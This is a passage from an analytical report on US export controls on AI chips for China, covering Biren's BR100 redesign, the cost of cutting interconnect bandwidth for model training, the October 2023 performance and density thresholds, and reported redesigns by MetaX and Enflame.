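The rule's wording gives this reading some support. BIS excluded traffic to volatile memory, which in an accelerator like the BR100 sits in the same package as the processor. If everything in a package were one integrated circuit, traffic to that memory would be internal and would not need an exclusion. The argument is not conclusive, because many graphics cards have memory outside the package, and BIS would have needed the exclusion for them anyway. It was also reasonable for Biren to calculate for the whole package, because customers buy the packaged chip and manufacturers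 publish specifications for it.

The third reading concerns the eighth port. SemiAnalysis complained that officials could not check whether a circuit was disabled, but that is more a problem of enforcement than of what the rule means. If the port was permanently disabled, a seven-link BR100 complied on the package reading, whether or not an inspector could prove the port was disabled. SemiAnalysis offered no evidence that the port could be turned back on, and Biren published no evidence that it was permanently disabled.

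The BR104's die carries the circuits for the 896 GB/s link, but the product does not use them. SemiAnalysis wanted the BR104 restricted too, because it thought Chinese packaging companies could take BR104s apart with equipment from before 2010 and join the dies in pairs to make BR100s. It called this "entirely plausible" but gave no example of anyone doing it.

The gain would also have been limited. Two BR104s together have the same arithmetic speed as one BR100, and an assembler would have to destroy two working products to build the larger chip. The rebuilt chip would add a faster connection between the dies, at 896 GB/s instead of the 64 GB/s per BLink port available between two separate GPUs. That could be worth having for a large model, but the assembler would first have to remove the dies without damaging them.

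To accept this objection, officials would have had to restrict a card with 320 GB/s of external bandwidth, little more than half the limit, because someone might later repackage its die. The rule had no provision for this. It applied to what a chip could do or could be programmed to do, which did not include what its die could do in a new package.

SemiAnalysis describes Biren as trying to evade the sanctions. Nvidia had done much the same with the A800, which it sold openly. Biren's case was weaker because its chip had two dies, which allowed readings of the limit that did not apply to the A800. On the most natural reading, which counts the finished chip's external ports, its 576 GB/s was below the limit. But the other readings were plausible enough that a foundry with little to gain from the order had reason to refuse it.

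### Alibaba's chip

Less is known about the other redesign in the Financial Times report, which involved a new 5-nanometre AI chip from Alibaba's chip design subsidiary, T-Head. According to TechNode, a person familiar with T-Head said the team was studying how to alter the chip and that the work could take months and cost more than $10 million. That cost suggests a change to the silicon itself, whereas Biren disabled a port. The reports don't include the chip's specifications or the threshold it exceeded, so outsiders cannot work out how large a cut it needed.

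T-Head said on the record that its core products were only for Alibaba's own use and complied with all relevant regulations. The statement neither confirmed nor denied the redesign. A chip above both thresholds needed a licence for shipment to China even if Alibaba meant only to use it internally.

TechPowerUp noticed that SPEC, which publishes processor benchmarks, had dropped an Alibaba chip from its rankings because the chip was not available to buy. It suggested that the US rules might have affected this chip but had no evidence of a connection. *Further Chip Restrictions on China* reports that TSMC later warned customers including Alibaba that it would stop making their most advanced designs from 13 November 2024, so Alibaba had evidently kept some access to TSMC. It is not publicly known whether the 5-nanometre chip was altered, abandoned or made as first designed.

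### What Biren sold instead

Public sources also don't show whether any foundry made the seven-link BR100 in volume. Biren had no significant chip sales in 2022. Its accounts show that its entire revenue that year was 0.5 million yuan in agency fees, although its prospectus dates the commercial launch of its products to August 2022.

The products Biren began selling in 2023 had other names. In its prospectus, Biren says it has developed two chips, the BR106 and the BR110, and made a more powerful product, the BR166, by packaging two BR106 dies together. The list does not include the BR100 or BR104. Of Biren's 62 million yuan in revenue in 2023, 53 million came from one customer, which bought a cluster of 106M-line servers with custom software. Most of the other customers were small companies that bought equipment to try out. Revenue rose to 337 million yuan in 2024, mainly from 106M cards,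 and in the first half of 2025 a cheaper model, the 106C, made up a larger share of sales.

The BR106 may be the BR104's die under a new name, or a revised version of it. Biren says it took the BR106 from design to commercial launch in about three years, which matches the time from the company's founding in September 2019 to the launch of the BR100 and BR104. The BR166 also closely resembles the BR100. A broker's report, *壁仞科技 (06082)* (2026), gives it twice the computing power of the BR106 and a link of 896 GB/s between its dies, the same link speed as the BR100's. None of this proves the silicon is the same. If it is the same, Biren did eventually sell a two-die processor built from its smaller chip, though nothing suggests that anyone took finished BR104s apart to make it.

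It is also unclear who made the chips Biren sold in 2023. The Standard attributes the loss of TSMC to Biren's addition to the Entity List in October 2023, which would mean TSMC had resumed work after the suspension a year earlier. Biren's purchases fit that account to some extent. They fell by only about a fifth, from roughly 640 million yuan in 2022 to 510 million in 2023, based on the amounts and percentages the prospectus gives for its five largest suppliers. But those totals cover all suppliers, and the products Biren sold in 2023 cost it only 15 million yuan, so chips TSMC delivered before the suspension could have been enough.

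The accounts suggest that the Entity List designation did more financial damage than the suspension. Biren recorded a special loss of 108.7 million yuan on certain assets in 2023 and none in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO* links this loss to the Entity List but presents it as the company's whole loss for the year, which was 1,744 million yuan. Tom's Hardware also reports that Biren has since relied more on Chinese suppliers.

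Volume production of the two-die chip came much later than Biren had planned in 2022. According to Biren's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the company completed volume production of all versions of the BR106 and BR166 during 2025, three years after the BR100's launch. In the first half of 2026, Biren reported revenue of 1,235.5 million yuan, about 21 times its revenue a year earlier.

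## What a cut in interconnect bandwidth costs

Biren removed one of the eight BLink ports from the BR100's specification, which cut the bandwidth between its GPUs by an eighth but left their arithmetic speed unchanged. How much this would slow a customer's work depends on what the chips have to send each other and how often.

### What the chips send each other

Engineers have three main ways to divide a training job among chips, and large projects combine them. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculated the traffic for each in *The Life of a Token*, using a small language model with 128 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on eight GPUs.

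In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes a share of the training data. It then computes one gradient for each parameter, a value that shows how the parameter should change. The chips must combine their gradients before they update the model. This exchange is as large as the model, or 256 megabytes (MB) in the example, but it happens only once per update.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers of the model. Each chip needs to communicate only with its neighbors, passing intermediate results to the next chip and later sending gradients back to the previous one. In the example, about 50 MB crosses each boundary between chips in each direction for every batch of data.

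Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so the chips have to combine partial results before they can continue. Each exchange again moves about 50 MB, but there are four per layer, two on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. With the timings Avesani and colleagues assumed, the chips start a new exchange every 1.5 milliseconds on the forward pass. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, calls this method "chatty" and advises keeping it within one server. Slow direct links between GPUs therefore affect tensor parallelism the most.

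### One link in eight

The operation that combines gradients is called all-reduce, because it adds up every chip's values and gives all the chips the total. A common method arranges *N* chips in a ring and cuts the gradients into *N* pieces. The pieces move around the ring, and each chip adds its own values as they pass. After *N* − 1 steps, every chip holds the finished total for one piece. The finished pieces then go around the ring for another *N* − 1 steps, until every chip has all of them. If the gradients take up *M* gigabytes, each chip sends *M*/*N* at every step, which makes:

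data sent per chip = 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *M*

Patarasuk and Yuan proved that in any all-reduce at least one chip must send this much data, so a better algorithm would not reduce the figure. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) restates their theorem.

Apart from small start-up delays, the time a GPU needs to send data to other GPUs is the amount of data divided by the bandwidth in one direction. Biren's figures count both directions, so 512 GB/s of BLink bandwidth means 256 GB/s each way, and 448 GB/s means 224 GB/s each way.

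Take a model with 7 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient, which gives 14 GB of gradients. On eight chips, each chip sends 2 × 7/8 × 14 = 24.5 GB:

- With eight links: 24.5 ÷ 256 = 96 milliseconds
- With seven links: 24.5 ÷ 224 = 109 milliseconds

The exchange takes 14% longer with seven links, and that percentage is the same for any size of model.

The effect on a whole training step is smaller, because the chips spend most of the step on arithmetic. Suppose communication takes 20% of the step and the chips do no arithmetic in the meantime. The step then grows from 100 units of time to 80 + 20 × 8/7 = 102.9, so training takes about 3% longer. If communication took half of the step, training would take 7% longer. Software can also send the gradients for some layers while the chip is still calculating others. If the remaining links can carry all the traffic during the arithmetic, losing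 a link does not slow training. By comparison, getting under the processing threshold would have cut the BR100's speed by 71%.

### What the eighth link was for

Within a single server, even 3% is probably too high, because the all-to-all layout that Hong and Xu presented uses only seven of each GPU's links. This layout also allows a more direct all-reduce than the ring. Each GPU sends a different eighth of its gradients, 1.75 GB, to each of the other seven over that neighbour's own link, at 32 GB/s one way. Each GPU then adds up the piece it is responsible for and sends the total back to the others. The two exchanges take about 55 milliseconds each, or 109 in total, which matches the seven-link calculation because only seven links are in use. The original BR100 could have reached 96 milliseconds only if Biren had used the spare ports to double the connections between some pairs of GPUs,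 but Chips and Cheese describes one 64 GB/s link per pair.

The eighth link may have mattered more between servers, where Biren reportedly meant to use it. Chips and Cheese guessed that the network cards, the other route between servers, were slower than 200 gigabits per second, or 25 GB/s. A BLink port carries 32 GB/s one way. If each GPU had its own 200-gigabit card and could also use its eighth link to reach other servers, it would have had 57 GB/s of bandwidth to them. Removing the link would have cut that by 56%, to 25 GB/s, even though the total bandwidth in Biren's specification fell by only 10%.

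It is unclear whether Biren could have built such a network with the BR100. ServeTheHome's *Biren BR100 GPU for Datacenter Compute and AI Workloads* notes that the eight cards had external connectivity, which fits the plan. But linking many servers would probably have required a separate switch. The external switch that a Biren employee described to SemiAnalysis belonged to a different product generation, the 200 series.

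No public benchmark compares the BR100 with eight links to the BR100 with seven. Biren told ServeTheHome in August 2022 that it had submitted results to MLPerf Inference, but that was before the US rule, and this industry benchmark measures how fast a chip runs trained models, not how fast it trains them. The best evidence on slower links comes from Nvidia chips, including one that lost a much larger share of its bandwidth.

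### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

The server-module version of the H800 has 56% less NVLink bandwidth than the equivalent H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800s and described the work in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A few months later, its engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues gave more detail on the hardware in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

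DeepSeek had 256 servers with eight GPUs each. Inside a server, NVLink carried 200 GB/s one way in theory and about 160 in practice. Between servers, each GPU had its own 400-gigabit card for InfiniBand, a fast type of network. Each card carried 50 GB/s in theory and about 40 in practice.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that needs a lot of communication between GPUs. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to eight of them, plus one more that every token uses. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens had to travel to their experts and back. Without countermeasures, this traffic would have taken about as long as the arithmetic.

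DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient over the slower NVLink. It divided the model into 16 pipeline stages instead and saved enough memory elsewhere to make this possible. It also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that feeds data into the pipeline from both ends. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so the data for one can travel while the chip works on the other. This hid nearly all of the communication but required keeping two copies of the parameters in memory.

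DeepSeek's engineers also changed the model, restricting each token to experts in at most four servers, when its eight experts could otherwise have been in eight. A token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the other GPUs there, so the limit halves the worst-case network time. DeepSeek also sent tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved the traffic on the outward trip, though the results still came back at 16 bits.

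These measures took a good deal of specialised programming. During training, they also diverted up to 20 of each H800's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do its arithmetic, to communication.

DeepSeek showed that a skilled team could train a very large model with less than half the usual NVLink bandwidth. It did not publish a matching run on H100s, so its results do not show how much the cut slowed training. Export controls also explain only part of the engineering. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decision not to use tensor parallelism to the slower NVLink, but the routing limit dealt with the network between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed down. They describe the eight InfiniBand cards per server as compensation for the reduced NVLink. However, Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026), in *TRANSIT*, used H100 servers that had the full 900 GB/s of NVLink and the same ratio of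 one 400-gigabit card per GPU. A team training V3 on those servers would have had the same 50 GB/s per GPU between servers and a similar reason to overlap that traffic with computation.

Slow links can be harder to work around when a finished model generates text. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3, with one expert on each GPU, could produce at most 67 tokens per second for each user over a 400-gigabit network. The limit rose to about 1,200 over the links in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s one way. Both figures are theoretical and assume that communication is the bottleneck, so speed is proportional to bandwidth. On that assumption, a GPU that lost one of eight equally busy links would lose an eighth of its speed.

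### How training speed varies with link speed

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of slower links by training Llama3-70B on H100s, first with each network card running at 400 gigabits per second and then with each limited to 100. Training was 1.5 times as fast at the higher speed when they used a form of data parallelism on 24 GPUs. It was 2.4 times as fast when they used 16 GPUs, with tensor parallelism inside each server and data parallelism between servers.

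These results allow a rough estimate for a cut the size of Biren's. Reducing bandwidth to a quarter makes a transfer take 300% longer, while removing one link in eight makes it take 14% longer, about a twenty-first of the increase. If training time grew in proportion, the smaller cut would make training about 2.4% longer in the first setup and 6.7% longer in the second. The true figures would probably be lower, since a small increase in transfer time is easier to overlap with computation than a large one. The experiment slowed the network between servers, not the direct links between GPUs, so it applies to the BR100 only by analogy. Still, the estimate is close to the 3% in the worked example.

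One slow server can slow an entire training job. When Kim and colleagues slowed the network cards in one of 16 servers, training on all 64 GPUs ran at half its previous speed, because the other servers had to wait for it whenever they exchanged data. A customer who mixed seven-link and eight-link BR100s in one cluster might therefore have gained little from the extra links.

*FLUX* (2024) provides indirect evidence about links inside a server. It tested software that runs tensor-parallel communication at the same time as computation. On clusters of 128 GPUs, the largest training speedups were 5 to 10% on H800s, 4 to 5% on A100s with NVLink, and 24 to 37% on A100s with only PCIe, depending on which existing software it replaced. These gains may understate the time lost to communication, because the software may not hide all of it. But they suggest that the H800's links were a modest handicap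 even for tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek avoided, and that much slower links were a serious one.

Extra bandwidth also becomes less useful as links get faster. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) reports a simulation of a DeepSeek model with 236 billion parameters on 256 GPUs. With 300 GB/s links inside groups of four GPUs and a 200-gigabit network between groups, 53% of the communication overlapped with computation. Links of 1,800 GB/s, groups of 32 and a 400-gigabit network raised this to 79%. Doubling both speeds and quadrupling the group size then raised it only to 81%. The simulation changed all three together, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025), which simulated H100 servers with different network speeds, also found that the gains levelled off. On a slow network, it found that the time lost to communication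 grew rapidly as the model and the cluster got larger, so a bandwidth cut that hardly matters on eight GPUs could matter on several thousand.

DeepSeek has since calculated where the gains from more bandwidth should start to level off for its V4-Pro model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model performs 6,144 operations for every byte sent when a token visits an expert. A chip with 1 GB/s of bandwidth for every 6.1 teraflops of computing speed can therefore send all of this data while it computes, and bandwidth beyond that brings diminishing returns.

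By this measure, a BR100 working at its peak 16-bit speed of 1,024 teraflops would need about 167 GB/s one way. Seven links provide 224 GB/s, so it would not need the eighth. At its peak 8-bit speed the chip would need 333 GB/s, more than eight links provide, so losing one would slow it down. But few chips sustain their peak speed, and the BR100's relatively slow memory might have limited it before the links did. The calculation also assumes that all the experts fit on the eight GPUs of one server. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over eight servers, and on a cluster like that the BR100's speed would have depended much more on its network cards.

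## The October 2023 test: total performance and performance density

Within a year of its first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that limiting interconnect bandwidth does little to restrict training, because a chip with slower links can train a model almost as fast as the original. On 17 October 2023 it released a new definition of the chips that need a licence, which took effect a month later and sets no bandwidth limit. The new test uses total processing performance (TPP), a revised form of the 2022 processing score, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon.

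### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines TPP with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. In each computation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Chipmakers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2 and why 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the datasheet. The BR100 can do 512 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16 bits, so its score is 2 × 512 × 16 = 16,384, the same as in 2022.

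The formula cleared up two ambiguities in the old score. A unit that combines four signals with four weights now counts as performing four multiply-accumulates, or eight operations, instead of 15. Bit length is now that of the longest input to the multiplication, so a 32-bit running total can no longer double the score of a 16-bit circuit.

Much of the rest carried over, including the use of dense speeds, the highest-scoring bit length and the manufacturer's own published figures.

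CSET addresses the old question of whether an "integrated circuit" is a die or a package. It interprets the rule to mean that exporters calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board, and had done so since October 2022. If so, a designer would gain nothing by splitting a processor into several small dies in one package, or by mounting several weak chips on one board. This reading also supports counting the BR100's bandwidth for the whole package, which is how Biren got 576 GB/s. At least for boards, the reading is harder to reconcile with BIS's remark that the entry concerns the performance of "a single chip".

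### Performance density

The second number is a simple ratio:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, typically on a process of 16 nanometres or below. According to CSET, Assistant Secretary Kendler said at a November 2023 briefing that this area includes caches, the small fast memories on a logic die, but not separate stacks of HBM. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's performance density by adding memory stacks or cheap dies with older, flat transistors to the package.

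The BR100 has a density of 16,384 ÷ 1,074, or about 15.3. The BR104 has half the score on half the area, so its density is the same.

CSET describes performance density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, because newer processes and better designs fit more computing power into each square millimetre. The measure is imperfect because it also depends on clock speed. A chip running at a quarter of its normal frequency has a quarter of its normal performance density, although its silicon is no less advanced.

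### The tiers for data-centre chips

BIS used the two numbers to define three outcomes. The table shows what an exporter needs to send a data-centre chip to China. Each range includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to 3.2 | Density 3.2 to 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1600 to 2400 | Nothing | Nothing | Notification | Full licence |
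| 2400 to 4800 | Nothing | Notification | Notification | Full licence |
| 4800 or more | Full licence | Full licence | Full licence | Full licence |

A chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4800, or if its TPP is at least 1600 and its density is at least 5.92. Paragraph (a) of ECCN 3A090 covers these chips, and BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for China. Paragraph (b), the lower tier, covers chips with a TPP of 2400 to 4800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1600 or more and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. "Nothing" in the table means only that 3A090 does not apply. The exporter may still need a licence for another reason, such as an Entity List entry.

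In *All In*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) calculated both numbers for several well-known processors. The last column applies the tiers to their figures.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Needed for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biren BR100 | 16,384 | 15.26 | Full licence |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | Full licence |
| AMD MI250 | 5,792 | 3.76 | Full licence |
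| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Full licence |
| Google TPUv4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | Full licence |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Notification |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Nothing |
| Google TPUv3 | 1,968 | 3.04 | Nothing |

The A800 differed from the A100 only in its interconnect, so the two chips score the same under the new test. The H800 lost its exemption for the same reason, and Goujon and Kleinhans conclude that the rule also stopped sales of Gaudi2, a processor that Intel had cut down for China. The TPUv4 has a TPP below 4800 but still needs a full licence, because its small area gives it a high performance density.

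Goujon and Kleinhans point out that the density limit of 5.92 is just below the A100's 6.04. BIS had apparently used the A100 as its benchmark again, but a chip now had to be slowed much more to escape the controls. In 2022, Nvidia could have exempted the A100 by slowing it by 4%. Under the October 2023 rule, the same cut would leave it in the notification tier, with a TPP just under 4800 and a density of 5.8. To leave 3A090 altogether, its TPP would have to drop below 2400, a cut of 52%.

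### Notification instead of a licence

For the lower tier, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The seller needs a written purchase order, except for samples, and must notify BIS before the first shipment to China. BIS and other agencies then review the notification, and on the 25th calendar day BIS tells the seller through its online system whether the exception is available. One notification covers all shipments under the order, and later transfers inside China do not require notification.

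BIS can refuse a sale, so the exception works much like a licence. CSET calls it an "expedited license" and notes that nobody outside the government knew what standard BIS would apply. Sellers cannot use it for military customers or military uses, and it does not override an Entity List restriction. BIS said it created this tier so that it could assess each sale, because a buyer with enough resources could still train large AI systems on these chips.

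The exception is less useful to a Chinese designer than to Nvidia. It covers chips, computers and some software, but not the production technology in ECCN 3E001, under which BIS controls the design file. A Chinese company with a lower-tier chip might therefore receive the finished chips from Taiwan on 25 days' notice, but if it had used American design software, it would still need a licence to send TSMC the file. It would avoid both the notice and the licence only if its chip fell outside 3A090 altogether.

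### Why BIS changed the test

BIS kept studying the 2022 controls after they took effect, using press reports, public comments and intelligence. It found that some exempt chips, presumably Nvidia's A800 and H800, were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. This was a reason to stop exempting chips with slow links, but it does not by itself explain the density limit.

BIS introduced density to address a different workaround, in which buyers make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Suppose Biren had divided the BR100's silicon into four separate chips. Each would have had a TPP of 4,096, below the 4,800 limit, and together they would have matched the original's arithmetic speed. But each chip's area would have shrunk in the same proportion as its TPP, so its density would have stayed at 15.3 and it would still have needed a full licence.

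Density does not matter below a TPP of 1,600. If Biren had divided the silicon into 11 chips instead of four, each would have had a TPP of 1,489 and needed no licence under 3A090. The density limit makes this workaround more expensive, since a buyer needs 11 packages, 11 sets of memory and many more links to replace one BR100. BIS overstated the limit's effect when it wrote that it "prevents the workaround". If CSET is right that exporters must add up the TPP of all the chips on a board, the 11 chips would also need separate boards.

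BIS could have dealt with small chips more simply by lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 for all chips. CSET thinks officials probably wanted a limit at about that level but found that, without further conditions, it would cover too much. The V100 and the TPUv3, for example, both have a TPP of about 2,000. These older data-centre chips need a lot of silicon for modest performance, so the density condition exempts them. A newer chip with the same TPP on a third of the area would need a full licence.

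Gaming cards were the other difficulty. *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS when the rule still included bandwidth, discusses a test based only on computing power. CNAS analyst Bill Drexel considered this simpler than finding a "sweet spot" between computing power and bandwidth. But according to the article, officials would have to restrict less powerful chips as well, which could affect a market for gaming processors worth $40 billion a year. A density test would not have solved this problem, because modern gaming chips are also dense, so BIS also considered a chip's intended use.

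CSET and the law firm Baker McKenzie both read the revised 3A090 entry as having removed interconnect bandwidth. A transfer rate of 150 GB/s remains only in the less restrictive entry, 3A991. BIS told a commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate in 3A090, but this reply has no legal effect because the entry, not the reply, amends the regulations. The reply may have been left over from an earlier draft.

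### The data-centre criterion

The tiers apply in full only to chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". 3A090 does not cover other chips with a TPP below 4800, regardless of their performance density. It covers those with a TPP of 4800 or more, but the seller can use the notification exception instead of getting a full licence under the entry. CSET gives the example of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which needs a notification for export to China.

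According to CSET, officials and lawyers decide what a chip is for by looking at whether it has features that only a data centre would want, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and at how the company describes it in press releases and datasheets. Interconnect bandwidth thus kept a small role as evidence of a chip's purpose.

The criterion is the least numerical part of the test and probably the easiest to argue about. Two chips with identical silicon can have different legal status if one company advertises to gamers and the other to cloud providers, and customers may put gaming cards in servers anyway. BIS asked the public how it might draw the line more precisely. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) propose using hardware features instead of marketing. They found that metrics combining such features with theoretical speed predicted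 a chip's performance on AI workloads much better than theoretical speed alone did.

Biren could hardly have used this exemption, because it had launched the BR100 as a server module and advertised it against Nvidia's data-centre chips. In any case, both of its products had a total performance far above 4800.

### What Biren would have had to cut

Under the 2022 test, Biren needed only to remove the BR100's eighth link, which cut total bandwidth by 10%. Under the 2023 test, the chip would need a full licence however many links it had.

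Only a cut in processing performance would help, and it would have to be very large.

| | BR104 | BR100 |
|---|---|---|
| Die area (mm²) | 537 | 1,074 |
| Original TPP | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| TPP for the notification tier | Below 3,179 | Below 4,800 |
| Cut required | 61% | 71% |
| TPP to leave 3A090 | Below 1,718 | Below 2,400 |
| Cut required | 79% | 85% |

The limits in the fifth row come from different parts of the test. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is not controlled if its density is below 3.2. The BR104 has an area of 537 mm², so its TPP must be below about 1,718 (3.2 × 537). The BR100 has twice the area, so the same density limit would put its TPP limit at 3,437. But once TPP reaches 2,400, the density must be below 1.6, and a BR100 at 2,400 has a density of 2.2, so its TPP must stay below 2,400.

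Biren could have met the limit by disabling most of the compute units or by lowering the clock speed from 1 gigahertz to about 210 megahertz for the BR104 and 146 megahertz for the BR100. The slowed BR100 would reach 150 teraflops at 16 bits, less than half the speed of the A100 and only a fifth faster than the A100's predecessor, the V100, which Nvidia could still sell in China without a licence under 3A090.

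The timing of the performance reduction could also matter. CSET notes that companies often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so a bare die may have a higher TPP than the finished product. If TSMC shipped uncut wafers to China for packaging, a BR104 die that Biren planned to slow down later could still be a controlled chip when it left Taiwan.

The two-die design would also have lost its purpose. Without a licence, two separate BR104s could have had a combined TPP of almost 3,437, while the BR100, with the same two dies in one package, could have had only 2,400. Biren would have had to give up 30% of the permitted performance for a faster connection between the dies. Since link speed no longer counted, it could have put fast connections between the separate cards instead. Designers had cut links to keep arithmetic performance in 2022, but from late 2023 they had to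 cut that performance and could add as many links as the hardware would support.

These figures are hypothetical for Biren, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added it and Moore Threads to the Entity List on the day it released the test. BIS said the two companies developed advanced computing chips, which could provide AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance. It did not accuse them of breaking the 2022 rule. The listing took effect immediately, a month before the new thresholds, with an allowance until 16 November for goods already in transit. Even a BR104 slowed to a fifth of its speed would then have faced the same presumption of denial as the original, and neither company could use the notification exception. Goujon and Kleinhans judged that the listing jeopardized the two companies' access to foundries like TSMC. Unlisted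 companies such as MetaX and Enflame could still take a weaker design to TSMC.

### The room left for large, slow chips

A designer who wanted more than a TPP of 1600 without any licence or notification needed a lot of silicon. The minimum area follows from the density limits:

- For a TPP just below 2400, the chip needs more than 2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 square millimetres.
- At a TPP of 2400, it needs more than 2,400 ÷ 1.6 = 1,500 square millimetres.
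- For a TPP just below 4800, it needs almost 4,800 ÷ 1.6 = 3,000 square millimetres.

The A100's die, at 826 square millimetres, is already close to the largest that chipmaking machines can print. The required area doubles at a total performance of 2400, so a single die can only get to just under that figure, and going higher takes at least two very large dies in one package. Reaching almost 4800 takes four dies, with more than three and a half times the A100's silicon for slightly less than the A100's performance.

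Within these limits, a designer can raise a chip's permitted performance by enlarging the die. At 537 square millimetres, a die like the BR104's may have a TPP of up to 1,718. If the designer enlarged it to just over 750 square millimetres without adding compute units, it could run 40% faster and remain uncontrolled. The extra area could hold more cache or even be blank, since BIS counts the whole die regardless of what is on it. A designer could also choose an older non-planar process, on which the same circuits take up more room. The result would resemble the V100, whose performance is roughly what BIS was willing to leave uncontrolled.

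The extra silicon is expensive. Fewer large dies fit on a wafer, and a single defect ruins more of it. Goujon and Kleinhans illustrate this with two chips from TSMC's 7-nanometre generation, assuming 20 random defects per wafer. About 600 of Apple's A13 phone processors, at 98 square millimetres each, fit on a wafer, and 580 of them work, a yield of 97%. Only 66 A100s fit, and 46 work, a yield of 70%. (In practice, companies sell some damaged dies with the faulty parts switched off.)

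On those figures, a wafer of A100-sized dies, each held just under a TPP of 2400, would have a total TPP of about 110,000, compared with 230,000 for a wafer of A100s. Dies the size of the A13 with the BR100's density would each have a TPP of about 1,500, which is below every limit, and a wafer of them would total 870,000. That last figure is too high, because a die that small would need much of its area for connections to memory and other chips. Even so, a designer who had to pay for silicon might well prefer many small, dense chips to a few large, slow ones, which is the substitution BIS had meant to discourage.

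Splitting work across small chips adds traffic between them, and each package needs its own memory, power supply and board space. A large die avoids some of this overhead, and running it slowly at a lower voltage saves energy per operation. But a large die may draw scrutiny from the foundry. At the BR100's transistor density, 750 square millimetres holds about 54 billion transistors, and BIS had told foundries to investigate designs with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM.

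The test does not limit how fast a chip can read its memory, so a designer can also compensate for slow arithmetic with faster memory. This helps most when a finished language model is in use. The model first processes the user's prompt (prefill), which depends heavily on arithmetic speed. It then produces its answer one token at a time (decoding), which usually depends more on memory speed. Ning and Wentzlaff searched for the best designs that complied with the US limits and found some that beat a restricted chip by 4% at prefill and 27% at decoding. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) lists the L2, L20 and H20 as the fastest chips Nvidia could still export under the rules of early 2025.

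A later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) does consider memory bandwidth, but only to decide which licence applications get a more open review. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed exports to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter meets further conditions. The BR100 is within both limits, with a TPP of 16,384 and memory bandwidth of 1,640 GB/s. But Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the change covers exports from the United States, and that most other applications still face a presumption of denial. The change does not help a Chinese designer whose chips come from Taiwan.

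## Other Chinese chips measured against the thresholds

The US added Biren to the Entity List in October 2023 but not MetaX or Enflame, so those two could keep using TSMC for chips below the new limits. Both reportedly brought TSMC designs for such chips before the end of that year.

### The Reuters report on MetaX and Enflame

*Chinese AI chip firms downgrading designs to secure TSMC production, sources say* (Potkin, 2024), a Reuters report of 4 June, cited four unnamed people. Two of them said that MetaX and Enflame had submitted weaker versions of their chips to TSMC in late 2023 to comply with the US limits. The same two said that MetaX had developed a downgraded product, the C280, and that its most advanced GPU, the C500, had run out in China earlier in 2024. The report does not give specifications for the C280 or name the Enflame chip.

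One of the four people had direct knowledge of the matter, but it is unclear whether that person was one of the two who described the redesigns. MetaX and Enflame did not respond to Reuters. TSMC declined to discuss individual customers and said only that it works with clients to comply with the rules. Bloomberg Law's *China AI Chipmakers Downgrade Designs to Keep TSMC Access* (2024) and Asia Times repeated the claim without adding sources, so the two people remain its only sources. Biren's change was easier to check because the new figure appeared on the company's website.

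Asia Times also suggested that TSMC might never have made the C500 in volume. MetaX had finished basic tests of the chip on 13 June 2023 and planned to start mass production at the end of the year, by which time the new rule was in force. According to MetaX's draft prospectus (2025) for its Shanghai share sale, mass production began in February 2024, three months after the rule took effect. If the C500 ran out early that year, customers had probably bought up a first batch.

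### How far MetaX would have had to cut

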